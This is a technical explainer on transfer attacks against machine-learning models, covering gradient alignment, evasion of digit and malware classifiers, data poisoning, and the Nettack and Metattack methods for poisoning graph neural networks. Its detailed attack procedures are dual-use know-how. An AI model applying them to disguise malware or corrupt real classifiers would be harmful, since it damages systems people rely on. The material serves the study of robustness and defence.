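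Suppose a model learns a single weight $w$ by minimising $\frac12\sum_i (w - x_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2} w^2$ over $n$ training values, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of regularisation. The derivative of the learned weight with respect to one training value $x_c$ is $\partial w/\partial x_c = 1/(n + \lambda)$. With 100 values and no regularisation, changing one value by 1 shifts the weight by 0.01. With $\lambda = 100$, the shift is half as large. Regularisation shrinks the poisoning gradient here, as it tends to shrink the input gradient in evasion attacks.

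The four-step argument then applies to poisoning, with these gradients in place of $g$ and $\hat g$. Alignment measures how similarly two models would respond, after training, to the same movement of a training point. It therefore depends on the models' training objectives as well as the functions they learn.

On a transductive graph, the victim predicts on the altered graph, so the loss also has a direct gradient with respect to the data, which the attacker must add to the implicit gradient. The implicit gradient is hard to use with deep networks because its formula assumes that training has settled at a well-behaved minimum and requires inverting a matrix with one row for every weight. Attackers can use meta-gradients instead.

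### Evasion of digit classifiers and malware detectors

In the digit experiment, Demontis and colleagues trained models to tell images of 8 from images of 9. They trained the victims on 5,900 images and the surrogates on a separate 5,900, then attacked 1,000 test images. They repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data.

The experiments covered five types of model: a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by the widest possible gap; an SVM with a curved boundary; logistic regression; a ridge classifier; and a small neural network. Each type had a simple version with strong regularisation and a complex one with weak or no regularisation. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, served only as victims because they have no gradient for an attack to follow.

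The attack pushed each image as far as the perturbation budget allowed, instead of stopping just across the surrogate's decision boundary. An image that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence is more likely to fool another model whose boundary lies in a slightly different place.

As predicted, the simple version of each model type had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under direct attack. It was also the better surrogate, causing more errors on average in the other models. Each of these differences held in all ten repetitions (p < 0.01, two-sided binomial test). Attacks built on surrogates trained on only a fifth of their data transferred about as well, so the attacker did not need a dataset as large as the victim's.

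Gradient alignment was also a good measure of transferability. When the surrogate's and victim's gradients were more closely aligned, the perturbation optimised on the surrogate was more similar to the one optimised on the victim, and the transferred attack caused errors at a rate closer to that of a direct attack. Both correlations were statistically significant.

The malware experiment used DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate Android apps and 5,000 malicious ones. The models learned from 30,000 apps, each described by 5,000 yes-or-no features such as the permissions it requests. The attacker tried to disguise 1,000 malicious apps by adding up to 30 features to each. The attacker was not allowed to remove features because that could have stopped the malware from working.

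Simple models were again harder to attack directly and worked better as surrogates, with p-values of 0.02 or lower for all five types. This suggests the measures can remain useful when changes are discrete, at least for models as simple as these.

Random forests were easy to fool in the digit experiment but much more robust in the malware experiment. On digits, some trees depended on tiny differences. One tree separated 8s from 9s by whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that slightly changes almost every pixel is likely to cross such a threshold in most trees. The malware attack changed only a few features, so most trees were unaffected.

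### Poisoning of digit and face classifiers

The poisoning experiments were smaller. For digits, Demontis and colleagues used 500 training images, 1,000 validation images to guide the attack and 1,000 test images. They added as many as 125 poisoned images, or 20% of the enlarged training set. For faces, they trained models to distinguish one frequently photographed person from five others, with 300 images each for training, validation and testing. They ran each experiment ten times.

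The surrogate models were linear and nonlinear SVMs, logistic regression and ridge classifiers. The target models also included random forests, ordinary neural networks and a convolutional network.

Complex models were again generally easier to attack directly, but simple surrogates no longer had a consistent advantage. The best surrogate was usually one whose regularisation matched the victim's. The main exceptions were simple logistic and ridge surrogates, whose attacks seemed to transfer better to linear victims regardless of the victims' regularisation. On digits, attacks from SVM surrogates with more variable losses even tended to transfer better.

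Demontis and colleagues attribute the difference between poisoning and evasion to the shape of the loss that the attacker maximises. In poisoning, this loss varied little between training samples for most models, so a smoother surrogate helped less. Alignment was therefore the more important factor, and it tended to be highest between models with similar regularisation.

The table gives p-values for the differences between simple and complex versions. The "direct" columns compare them as victims with 5% poisoned data, and the "transfer" columns compare them as surrogates with 20%.

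| Model type | Digits, direct | Digits, transfer | Faces, direct | Faces, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Ridge classifier | 0.02 | <0.01 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Curved SVM | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.11 |

On faces, none of the differences between surrogates was significant, which may be due to the small training sets. These tests also provide little evidence on whether a surrogate should match the victim, because they average each surrogate's results over all victims instead of comparing surrogates against each one. The evidence for matching is the pattern of error rates and alignments across pairs of models. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, repeats the advice to match the victim, but cites this study and one other for it.

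Some transferred poisons did more damage than poisons optimised directly on the victim. This conflicts with the first-order result, under which a direct attack should always reach the upper limit on damage. The direct attack probably got stuck at a low local maximum of the victim's irregular loss, while a smoother surrogate led the attacker to a higher one. The error rate under a direct attack is therefore not always the highest that poisoning can cause.

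Among the other victims, random forests were fairly robust to poisoning, as were neural networks when the poison came from simple linear surrogates. Those surrogates produced heavily distorted digits, and a flexible model may be able to fit such outliers individually without changing how it classifies everything else.

The neural networks' resistance may also have reflected the limits of the attacks available in 2019. Researchers then had no efficient way to optimise this kind of poison directly on a neural network, so the experiment used only surrogates of other types. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) later calculated exact gradients through the training of a deep network. By corrupting a small fraction of the CIFAR-10 training images, they lowered its accuracy from 92% to 78%, whereas the best earlier attack had lowered it only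 to 91%. This result shows that some poison can harm flexible networks, though it doesn't show that such poison transfers between models.

### When the slope is a poor guide

The first-order argument becomes less reliable as the loss becomes more curved. *TRS* (2021) analyzes this problem mathematically for evasion attacks. It calls a model $\beta$-smooth if moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the loss gradient by at most $\beta d$. A linear loss has $\beta = 0$, and a larger $\beta$ allows the loss to curve more sharply.

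For a $\beta$-smooth victim, the first-order estimate can be wrong by up to $\beta\epsilon^2/2$. In the earlier example, the estimate for the victim with gradient $(4, -3)$ was zero, but that victim's loss could rise by up to 0.25 if $\beta = 2$ and up to 2.5 if $\beta = 20$.

Low gradient alignment is not enough to prevent transfer. Two models' decision boundaries can lie extremely close together even though their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere, and a perturbation that crosses one boundary will then often cross the other. *TRS* proves that transfer must be low when the gradients are perpendicular and both models are smooth. It also gives a lower bound on the probability of transfer, and this bound rises with alignment and smoothness. The bound uses the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients on any input, so it is better for showing whether these properties raise or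 lower transfer than for predicting a success rate.

Researchers usually measure the alignment between the surrogate's and victim's gradients at the unaltered input, but a multi-step attack calculates a new gradient after every step. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) found that these gradients can drift apart as the attack proceeds. Later steps may then raise the surrogate's loss while adding little to the victim's.

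The victim model's margin on an input also affects whether a rise in loss causes an error. The model can still classify the input correctly after a large rise if the margin is wide, but a small rise can be enough to change the prediction for an input near the decision boundary.

Attackers cannot compute the size of the victim's gradient, or its alignment with the surrogate's, because they lack access to the victim. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of attacks on commercial image-recognition services, used local models as stand-in victims because the services did not reveal their gradients. Altered images with larger gradients on the stand-in victim tended to transfer better, regardless of how they were made. This agrees with the 2019 result, although the 2022 study measured gradients at the altered image instead of the original one.

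An attacker can still measure variability on their own models, and can estimate their alignment with a victim by training several plausible stand-ins for it. For a poisoning attack, Demontis and colleagues recommend finding out how strongly the victim is regularised and training a surrogate with a similar level of regularisation.

### Tests on deep image networks

The 2019 study used mostly shallow models and only two classes. The most detailed later test on deep networks is *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023). They trained surrogates in many ways on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked four victims on each dataset. They then calculated how closely attack success followed the surrogates' properties.

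The surrogate's alignment with the victim was the best single predictor of attack success. Its correlation with success ranged from 0.59 to 0.92, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation for the surrogate's smoothness ranged from 0.41 to 0.77. Together the two properties accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success, depending on the victim and the budget. The surrogate's accuracy on clean images had little relation to attack success.

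The relative importance of alignment and smoothness changed with the attacker's budget, much as the first-order argument would suggest. The starting direction matters most for a small perturbation, but for a larger one it also matters whether that direction stays useful. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 4 of 255 levels, the correlation with success averaged 0.89 for alignment and 0.51 for smoothness. At 16 levels, the averages were 0.70 and 0.74.

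The cosines were small. A ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG-16 victim, two different convolutional designs, had an average cosine of only 0.14 on CIFAR-10. The attack still fooled the VGG-16 on 71% of images when it could change each pixel by up to 8 levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.14 is well above chance. If the victim's gradient is large, a fraction of the maximum damage is enough to cause an error.

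The results only partly support the advice to use simple surrogates. Zhang and colleagues found that penalising the size of the input gradient produced very smooth models. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model towards weights whose neighbours also give a low loss, produced less smooth ones. The less smooth models were better surrogates in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on CIFAR-10 but worse in 11 of 12 on ImageNette, so smoothness alone could not explain both results.

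Adversarial training had a similarly mixed effect, improving surrogates when it was mild and making them worse when it was strong. Mild training quickly smoothed the loss and only slightly reduced alignment with ordinary victims. Stronger training added little smoothness but reduced alignment further.

Part of the reason may be that the surrogate and victim were no longer learning from similar data. Zhang and colleagues tested this with mixup, which trains a model on blends of two images and their labels. Training the surrogate with mixup reduced its alignment with an ordinary VGG-16 from 0.14 to 0.04. But when the VGG-16 was also trained with mixup, its alignment was higher with a mixup surrogate (0.16) than with an ordinary one (0.04).

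But better alignment did not lead to better attacks here. Attacks made on the ordinary surrogate fooled the mixup victim on 69% of images, compared with 54% for attacks made on the mixup surrogate. Mixup mostly made models less smooth on CIFAR-10, which may have cancelled the benefit of sharing a training method.

*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) tracked surrogates through training and similarly found that alignment doesn't fully explain transfer. For every pair of models, victim accuracy under attack was lower when alignment was higher. But many surrogates later produced attacks that transferred less well, without any clear drop in alignment, so something else about them must have changed.

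*RobustBlack* (2024) measured gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that robust victims were better aligned with robust surrogates than with ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. Using a robust surrogate improved the attacks, but the best success rate against the strongest defence was only 12.5%. Success may have stayed low despite the better alignment because the victim's gradients were small, like the gradient $(0.4, 0.3)$ in the example.

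### Averages and individual attacks

A measure that ranks surrogates well on average may still fail to predict whether a particular perturbation will transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) tested sets of adversarial examples on 100 victim models and concluded that it is hard to predict whether a specific perturbation will work on a specific victim. Changing only the random choice of weights used in training the surrogate noticeably altered how well the attacks transferred. The variability measure from 2019 captures a similar instability, but one that comes from resampling the training data.

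*The Scissors Effect* (2026) tested whether alignment explains individual outcomes when the attacker uses a common technique, randomly resizing the image while calculating gradients. On average, resizing improved the alignment of ordinary surrogates and worsened that of robust ones. But among 311 images that both models classified correctly, alignment fell no more on the images where resizing spoiled the attack than on the rest. The attack took ten steps, and its outcome depended on the whole path, not just the gradient at the start.

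*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) transferred attacks between an ordinary neural network, a quantum circuit trained as a classifier, and other models, and found no relationship between alignment and damage even on average (correlation 0.20, p = 0.70). However, it tested so few pairs of models that it could have detected only a very strong relationship. The study also concluded that the differences in damage were probably an artefact of how its surrogate had been fitted. If so, there was no real effect of direction for alignment to predict.

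### Evidence from graphs

The first-order argument assumes small, gradual changes, but a link can only be added or removed. Zügner and colleagues found that gradients were often a poor estimate of how changing a link would affect the loss, and sometimes even had the wrong sign.

Graph researchers have mostly compared surrogates by the damage their attacks cause, without measuring alignment. *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* (2023) tested two surrogates, a GCN and SGC (a simplified GCN without the non-linear functions between layers), against ten types of GNN, including several designed to resist attacks. Attacks made with the GCN were usually much stronger, so a surrogate's simplicity can't be all that matters. SGC sometimes did better when the victim was also SGC, which fits the idea that the surrogate should resemble the victim.

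How the surrogate is trained also affects poisoning attacks on graphs. *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2021) trained the surrogate so that its internal description of the nodes better preserved the distances between them. When the surrogate and victim had the same architecture, the resulting poisons caused more errors than those of existing methods in every untargeted experiment. The new surrogate also improved transfer from a GCN to ChebNet, a GNN that uses a different rule for combining neighbours. These comparisons can't separate the effect of better alignment from that of a more stable loss.

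## How is a graph altered with one model so that another model fails?

Nettack, the method behind the 2018 experiment on Cora-ML, chooses links by calculating exactly how each permitted change would affect the target node's score in the surrogate, a simplified GCN, rather than by using gradients. The attacker makes the most harmful change, repeats the calculation on the altered graph, and stops on reaching the limit on changes.

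Zügner and colleagues keep the surrogate's weights fixed, so the attacker does not have to work out how training would respond to each change. This reduces the bilevel problem to an ordinary search. Metattack, a later method based on meta-gradients, does account for how training responds.

### A GCN without its non-linear step

A two-layer GCN computes

$$Z = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\hat A\,\sigma(\hat A X W^{(1)})\,W^{(2)}\big), \qquad \hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$$

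where the softmax turns each node's class scores into probabilities. To obtain the surrogate, Zügner and colleagues remove the non-linear function $\sigma$. The two weight matrices then multiply into a single matrix $W$, and the scores become

$$S = \hat A^2 X W$$

with one row for each node and one column for each class. The attacker can ignore the softmax because it doesn't affect the difference between two classes' log-probabilities. The surrogate is close to SGC, the simplified GCN from the comparison of surrogates above, as *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) points out.

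The product $XW$ gives every node a score for each class based on its own words. The matrix $\hat A^2$ determines how much the scores of node $v$ count towards the prediction for node $u$:

$$[\hat A^2]_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}} \sum_k \frac{\tilde a_{uk}\,\tilde a_{kv}}{\tilde d_k}$$

The sum covers every two-step route from $u$ to $v$ through a node $k$. A step can stay in place because each node has a link to itself. Routes through well-connected nodes contribute little because $\tilde d_k$ is large. Adding or removing a link doesn't change $XW$, so the attacker only has to calculate how the target's row of $\hat A^2$ changes.

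### Four false links

A small example shows why a few links can be enough. Suppose a positive score means the correct class, and a target node and its two neighbours each score +1. A simple model classifies the target by the average of these three scores. If the attacker links the target to $k$ nodes that score −1, the average becomes $(3-k)/(3+k)$. A different model adds the target's own score to the average of its neighbours' scores, which gives $1 + (2-k)/(2+k)$.

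| False links | Plain average, including the target | Target's own score plus its neighbours' average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | −0.14 | 0.67 |

The plain average turns negative at four false links, the budget Zügner and colleagues allowed for a node with two links. They set the budget at the target's degree (its number of links) plus two because nodes with many links are harder to attack. In this example, degree plus two is also the fewest false links that turn the plain average negative for a node of any degree.

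The second model never reaches zero, however many false links the attacker adds, because the neighbours' average always stays above −1. GraphSAGE, another widely used GNN, similarly keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours' average. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021) analysed this design in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, using a simplified linear GNN on a graph where neighbours tend to share a class. They proved that a harmful change to one link does less damage when a node's own features get more weight than they would in a plain average.

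The example keeps the model's weights fixed and gives each node a single fixed score. A real victim model learns its weights from the altered graph, and a paper's own words may be only weak evidence of its topic. When Zhu and colleagues retrained models on versions of Cora altered by Nettack, with a budget equal to each target's degree, accuracy on the targets fell from 83% to 18% for a GCN and from 82% to 37% for GraphSAGE. Keeping the node's own features separate, as GraphSAGE does, helped far less than the example suggests.

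A GCN can also be easier to mislead than the plain average, because it gives more weight to neighbours with few links. Suppose the target's two real neighbours have four links each, and each false neighbour had one link before the attack. With three false links, one GCN layer gives the target's own score a weight of $1/6$. The real neighbours contribute $2/\sqrt{30}$ and the false ones $-3/\sqrt{18}$, for a total of −0.18, so three false links are now enough. On two graphs where neighbours often belong to different classes, Zhu and colleagues found that almost all of Nettack's changes involved nodes with one or two links.

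### Choosing changes one at a time

Nettack measures its progress on the target node $v$ with the surrogate loss

$$\mathcal L_s = \max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}} S_{vc} - S_{v c_{\text{old}}}$$

where $c_{\text{old}}$ is the target's original class. This is the classification margin with its sign reversed, so a positive value means that the surrogate now misclassifies the target. If the original class has a score of 2.0 and the best alternative has 1.2, the loss is −0.8. The attacker may not know the true class and can use the surrogate's prediction instead. In the 2018 experiment the two were the same, because Zügner and colleagues attacked only nodes that the surrogate had classified correctly.

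The algorithm repeats three steps until the budget runs out:

1. List every change to a link or word that the attack's limits allow.
2. Calculate the surrogate loss that would follow from each change.
3. Make the change that gives the highest loss, and start again from the altered graph.

In Cora-ML, an attacker can add or remove a link between the target and any of 2,809 other nodes, so a budget of four changes requires about 11,000 link calculations. Each one is quick because changing a link affects the degrees of only two nodes and the routes through them, so the attacker can update the old values instead of recalculating the whole matrix. The running time grows in proportion to the number of changes.

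Word changes are simpler still. Adding word $i$ to node $u$ raises the score of an alternative class $c$, relative to the original class, by

$$[\hat A^2]_{vu}\,\big(W_{ic} - W_{i c_{\text{old}}}\big)$$

The first factor is how much node $u$ counts towards the target's prediction, and the second is how strongly the word favours the alternative class. Removing the word has the opposite effect.

When Nettack could alter both links and words on Cora-ML, it made the surrogate misclassify the target after about three changes on average. Link changes raised the loss more than word changes. Nettack searches greedily, taking the best single change at each step, so it can miss pairs of changes that have little effect separately but a large effect together.

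Nearly all the useful link changes are additions. Zhu and colleagues examined 150 successful single-link attacks by Nettack on Cora. In 149 of them, Nettack added a link to a node of another class, and in the other it removed a link to a node of the same class. An extended version of the 2018 study, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), identified patterns in Nettack's changes and proposed them as a first step towards detecting such attacks.

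### Why exact scores beat gradients for links

To use a gradient, the attacker has to treat a link as a number between 0 and 1, measure the slope at 0, and assume it stays the same up to 1.

In the plain-average example, a false link of strength $a$ gives a score of $(3-a)/(3+a)$. The slope at $a = 0$ is $-2/3$, so a linear estimate gives a score of 0.33 after one full link, but the true score is 0.50. The same estimate gives a negative score after two links, while the true score becomes negative only after four. The slope flattens as the attacker adds links because each new link dilutes those already there.

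The attacker could recalculate the gradient after each change, but each step would still be a jump from 0 to 1. The gradient's error depends on the degrees of the nodes involved, so it varies between candidate links. A greedy attacker needs only a correct ranking of the candidates, but this variation can make the gradient rank them wrongly.

Nettack uses a gradient to evaluate word changes but not link changes. The surrogate's scores are linear in the words, so the gradient gives the exact effect of changing one. For a link, Nettack calculates the surrogate's score with the link changed. The result is exact only for the surrogate with its weights fixed, and is an approximation for the victim. Some later studies, including *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026), describe Nettack as a gradient-based attack, which is accurate only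 for word changes.

### Limits intended to hide the changes

People can compare an altered photograph with the original, but they can't easily inspect a graph with thousands of links. Zügner and colleagues therefore added two statistical limits to the budget, one for links and one for words.

The limit on links protects the degree distribution, which is how many nodes have one link, two links and so on. In many real networks this roughly follows a power law, where the share of nodes with $d$ links is proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$. Before accepting a link change, Nettack tests whether a single value of $\alpha$ explains the clean and altered graphs about as well as two separate values do:

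$$\Lambda = 2\,\big[\ell(\text{separate}) - \ell(\text{shared})\big] < 0.004$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the power laws fit the observed degrees. The threshold is very strict, since a conventional test would reject only above 3.84. This test would reject 95% of the time even if the two sets of degrees were independent samples from the same power law. In December 2021 Zügner and colleagues corrected a sign error in the test's log-likelihood formula in both the paper and the published code, so experiments with the older code may not have applied the limit as intended.

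The limit on words prevents Nettack from adding a word that would look out of place. Suppose someone picks a random word from a paper's abstract, then picks a random word that appears alongside it somewhere in the dataset. The chance of arriving at a new word $i$ is

$$p(i \mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}$$

where $S_u$ is the set of words in the abstract, $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ ever appear together and 0 otherwise, and $d_j$ is the number of words that appear with $j$. Nettack may add the word only if this chance is more than half of the highest possible value. It may always remove a word, since this creates no new combination.

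For example, suppose an abstract contains two words, the first of which appears with 4 other words in the dataset and the second with 20. The highest possible chance is the average of 1/4 and 1/20, or 0.15, so the threshold is half of that, 0.075. A new word that has appeared only with the first word has a chance of 0.125 and passes, while one that has appeared only with the second has a chance of 0.025 and fails.

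With this limit, the words Nettack changed most often in papers about neural networks included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference". Without it, they included "david" and "efforts", which rarely or never appeared in that class. The two limits only slightly weakened the attack on the surrogate. Without the link limit, though, the altered graph's degree distribution moved further from the original with each change.

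### Direct and influencer attacks

Nettack also restricts which nodes the attacker controls. Every altered word must belong to one of these nodes, and every altered link must connect to at least one of them. In a direct attack, the attacker controls only the target. For influencer attacks, the 2018 experiment picked five of the target's neighbours at random.

Zügner and colleagues illustrate the difference with websites and social networks. A site owner who wants their own page classified differently could attack directly by rewriting it or buying likes and followers. Someone without access to the target could hijack the accounts of its friends.

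The formula for $\hat A^2$ shows why influencer attacks are weaker. Suppose a target has two links, one of them to a neighbour with four links, and a false node starts with one link. If the attacker connects the false node directly to the target, the false node's scores have a weight of 0.17 in the target's prediction. If the attacker connects it to the neighbour instead, the weight is 0.06, because the false node can then reach the target only through the neighbour, whose other links dilute its influence. The attacker can also change the neighbour's words, but those are only one part of what the target receives.

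### How the 2018 experiment worked

Zügner and colleagues used two graphs besides Cora-ML, which has 7,981 links. Citeseer, another citation network, has 2,110 papers and 3,757 links. Polblogs has 1,222 US political blogs and 16,714 links between them. It includes no words from the blogs, so the attacker could change only links.

They divided each graph at random into labelled nodes (20%) and unlabelled nodes (80%). They trained the surrogate on half of the labelled nodes and used the other half to decide when to stop training. They then chose 40 targets from the unlabelled nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the 10 with the widest margins, the 10 with the narrowest, and 20 at random. They did this for five random divisions of each graph, giving 200 targets per graph.

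Each attack altered the graph for a single target. Zügner and colleagues then trained each type of victim model ten times on that altered graph and recorded how often it classified the target correctly. Each figure below for an attacked graph therefore summarises 2,000 training runs.

The experiment compared Nettack with two simpler direct attacks. One used gradients to choose which links to add or remove, and the other linked the target to random nodes of other classes. The table shows the percentage of targets classified correctly.

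| Graph and victim | Clean graph | Nettack, direct | Gradient | Random links | Nettack, influencer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, GCN | 90 | 1 | 3 | 61 | 67 |
| Cora-ML, Column Network | 82 | 17 | 18 | 52 | 68 |
| Cora-ML, DeepWalk | 84 | 2 | 10 | 46 | 59 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 88 | 2 | 7 | 60 | 62 |
| Citeseer, Column Network | 71 | 20 | 23 | 52 | 54 |
| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 76 | 1 | 5 | 38 | 48 |
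| Polblogs, GCN | 93 | 6 | 41 | 36 | 86 |
| Polblogs, Column Network | 63 | 47 | 55 | 56 | 62 |
| Polblogs, DeepWalk | 92 | 6 | 37 | 30 | 91 |

The 2018 paper's table swaps the clean results for Column Networks and DeepWalk, giving 84% and 82% respectively on Cora-ML. The poster by Zügner and colleagues has them in the right order, and their conference slides confirm that DeepWalk fell from 83.8% to 2.1%. The difference is small on Cora-ML but large on Polblogs, where the swapped figures would make DeepWalk look much more accurate after an influencer attack than before it.

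### What the comparisons reveal

Direct attacks transferred well to DeepWalk, even though it doesn't average features as the surrogate does. Column Networks were more resistant, particularly on Polblogs. It is hard to say how much accuracy they lost there, because the poster reports a drop from 63% to 47% and a 2019 summary by Zügner and colleagues reports a drop from 82% to 46%.

The gradient attack was nearly as strong as Nettack against the GCN on Cora-ML, but this doesn't isolate the benefit of exact scoring, because Nettack could also change words. The DeepWalk and Polblogs results give a fairer comparison, since both involve links only. DeepWalk stayed correct on 2% of Cora-ML targets after Nettack and 10% after the gradient attack. On Polblogs, the GCN stayed correct on 6% of targets after Nettack and 41% after the gradient attack, which did less damage than adding random links (36%).

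In all nine rows, random links attached directly to the target did more damage than Nettack's chosen changes to its neighbours, so access to the target mattered more than careful selection. Influencer attacks had little effect on Polblogs, lowering the GCN's accuracy from 93% to 86% and DeepWalk's from 92% to 91%. One likely reason is that a blog in this graph has about 27 links on average, compared with fewer than six for a paper in Cora-ML, so five neighbours have only a small share of the influence on a blog.

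Direct attacks also worked on well-connected targets. After the attack, only 0.3% of nodes with up to five links and 5% of nodes with more than 100 links were still classified correctly. However, the attacker was allowed more changes for nodes with more links, including over 100 changes around each node in the second group. The result therefore doesn't show that a few changes would mislead a classifier about a well-connected node.

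### Attacks with only part of the graph

To test an attacker who doesn't know the whole graph, Zügner and colleagues trained the surrogate on only part of Cora. They selected the target's neighbours first, then the neighbours' neighbours, and so on until they had the required share of the graph. They then copied the changes chosen with the surrogate into the full graph and trained a GCN on it.

Direct attacks succeeded with 10% of the graph visible and influencer attacks with 75% visible, but both needed more changes than when the full graph was visible.

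The visible 10% was the most useful part of the graph to the attacker, because it began with the nodes within two links of the target, which a two-layer GCN uses to classify the target. A random tenth of the graph would probably miss most of them. The attacker also had accurate data for the visible part, so the test doesn't cover attackers who have to guess the target's links or train a surrogate on a similar graph from elsewhere. The only victim model in the experiment was a GCN, so it doesn't show whether less informed attacks transfer as well to DeepWalk or Column Networks.

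### Other targets and smaller budgets

The choice of targets probably made the attack look somewhat stronger than it would be on typical nodes. Zügner and colleagues excluded nodes that the surrogate already misclassified, because an attacker gains nothing by attacking them. But Zhu and colleagues argue that selecting nodes this way favours GCNs over other types of model in comparisons of accuracy. A GCN is likely to do well on nodes that a similar surrogate has already classified correctly.

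Zhu and colleagues instead chose three sets of 60 targets at random and let Nettack change only links, with a budget of two fewer changes than in 2018. The GCN's accuracy on Cora fell from 83% to 18%, compared with 1% after the attack in the original experiment. The smaller budget may explain part of the difference.

Ma and colleagues tested a much smaller budget. Their targets had more than ten links each, and Nettack could make at most five changes per target. The 2018 rule would have allowed 13 changes for a node with 11 links. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on these targets with conventional word features, before the attack and after training on the graph with five changes per target. The pre-attack figures are calculated from the reported drops.

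| Graph | Nodes | Clean graph | After Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 85% | 58% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 89% | 71% |
| Products sold together on Amazon (sample) | 12,011 | 85% | 75% |
| Computer science papers from 2023 onwards (sample) | 13,167 | 68% | 56% |

Nettack therefore also works on graphs several times larger than those in the original experiment, and on nodes whose real neighbours still outnumber the false ones. But it does much less damage there, and most targets are still classified correctly. On Cora, features from language models reduced the damage further, and the best GCN using them still classified 68% of the targets correctly.

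The surrogate's design also limits how well the attack transfers. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019) compared Nettack with an attack designed for a different family of graph classifiers. Nettack was the strongest attack on a GCN, but the other attack was stronger on LINE, which learns a description of each node from its links. Nettack's good transfer to DeepWalk therefore doesn't guarantee that it is the best attack on every method that relies on links.

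### When the correct answer changes too

An attack that replaces most of a node's neighbourhood may change the information the graph contains about that node, as well as causing the classifier to mislabel it. Preserving the degree distribution doesn't prevent this. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) points out that repeatedly swapping the ends of two random links could rewire the whole graph without changing any node's degree.

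They measured the problem on artificial graphs with two classes. They knew the rules that generated the data, so they could calculate each node's most likely class. The graphs had about as many links per node as Cora. In one version, the best possible classifier could reach 68% accuracy using the features alone and 92% using the links as well.

In that version, a budget of the target's degree plus two was enough to change the most likely class of 99.4% of targets, while one false link changed it for 9.1%. When the features alone allowed 99.3% accuracy, the larger budget changed the most likely class of only 9.1% of targets.

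Some of the errors in the 2018 experiment may therefore be reasonable conclusions from misleading data. No one knows the rules that generated Cora-ML, so we can't count such errors in the same way. But a change in the evidence is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because random links to other classes did far less damage under the same budget rule.

Gosch and colleagues also tried a deliberately weak attack on a GCN trained on Cora-ML, without retraining it. They linked each target to nodes from one other class whose words were similar to the target's. For targets with a single real link, the GCN's prediction typically stayed the same even after more than ten of these false links were added. Nettack is allowed three changes for such a node, so its success depends heavily on which nodes it connects to the target, as well as how many.

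The objection matters most when researchers use Nettack to judge a classifier's robustness, because a good classifier should sometimes change its answer when the evidence changes. It matters less when they are judging whether the poisoning works, because false citations don't change a paper's topic, and anyone who relies on the victim's prediction still gets the wrong topic.

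## What is gained by optimising against the training process itself?

Nettack keeps the surrogate's weights fixed, so it can't account for how a false link changes what a model learns. That change can harm predictions even for nodes far from the link. Metattack (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) also estimates this effect and is designed to lower accuracy across the whole graph.

In a toy model, one labelled node has feature 1 and label +1, and each node's score is a single weight $w$ times the average feature $h$ of that node and its neighbours. The training loss is $-wh$, with $h$ taken at the labelled node, so each training step raises $w$ by $0.1h$. If the labelled node has no neighbours, $h = 1$, and ten steps starting from $w = 0$ give $w = 1$. A distant unlabelled node whose average feature is 1 then scores 1.

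Now the attacker links the labelled node to a node with feature −1. The average $h$ becomes 0, so the weight stays at 0 during training, and the distant node's score falls from 1 to 0. An attacker who treats the weight as fixed at 1 would calculate that this link has no effect on the distant node.

### The meta-gradient

Metattack treats the graph as a setting of the training procedure, much as a developer might treat the learning rate. The surrogate learns by gradient descent with step size $\alpha$:

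$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A)\big)$$

Every step uses the adjacency matrix $A$, so the final weights $\theta_T$ depend on $A$ through all $T$ steps. Writing the steps out one after another is called unrolling. The chain rule then gives the derivative of a loss $\mathcal L$, measured after training, with respect to the links:

$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}}\mathcal L = \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial f}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}\right)$$

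The term $\partial f/\partial A$ is the effect of a link on predictions when the weights stay the same. The other term is the effect through the weights, which builds up during training:

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA} = \frac{d\theta_t}{dA} - \alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A)\big)$$

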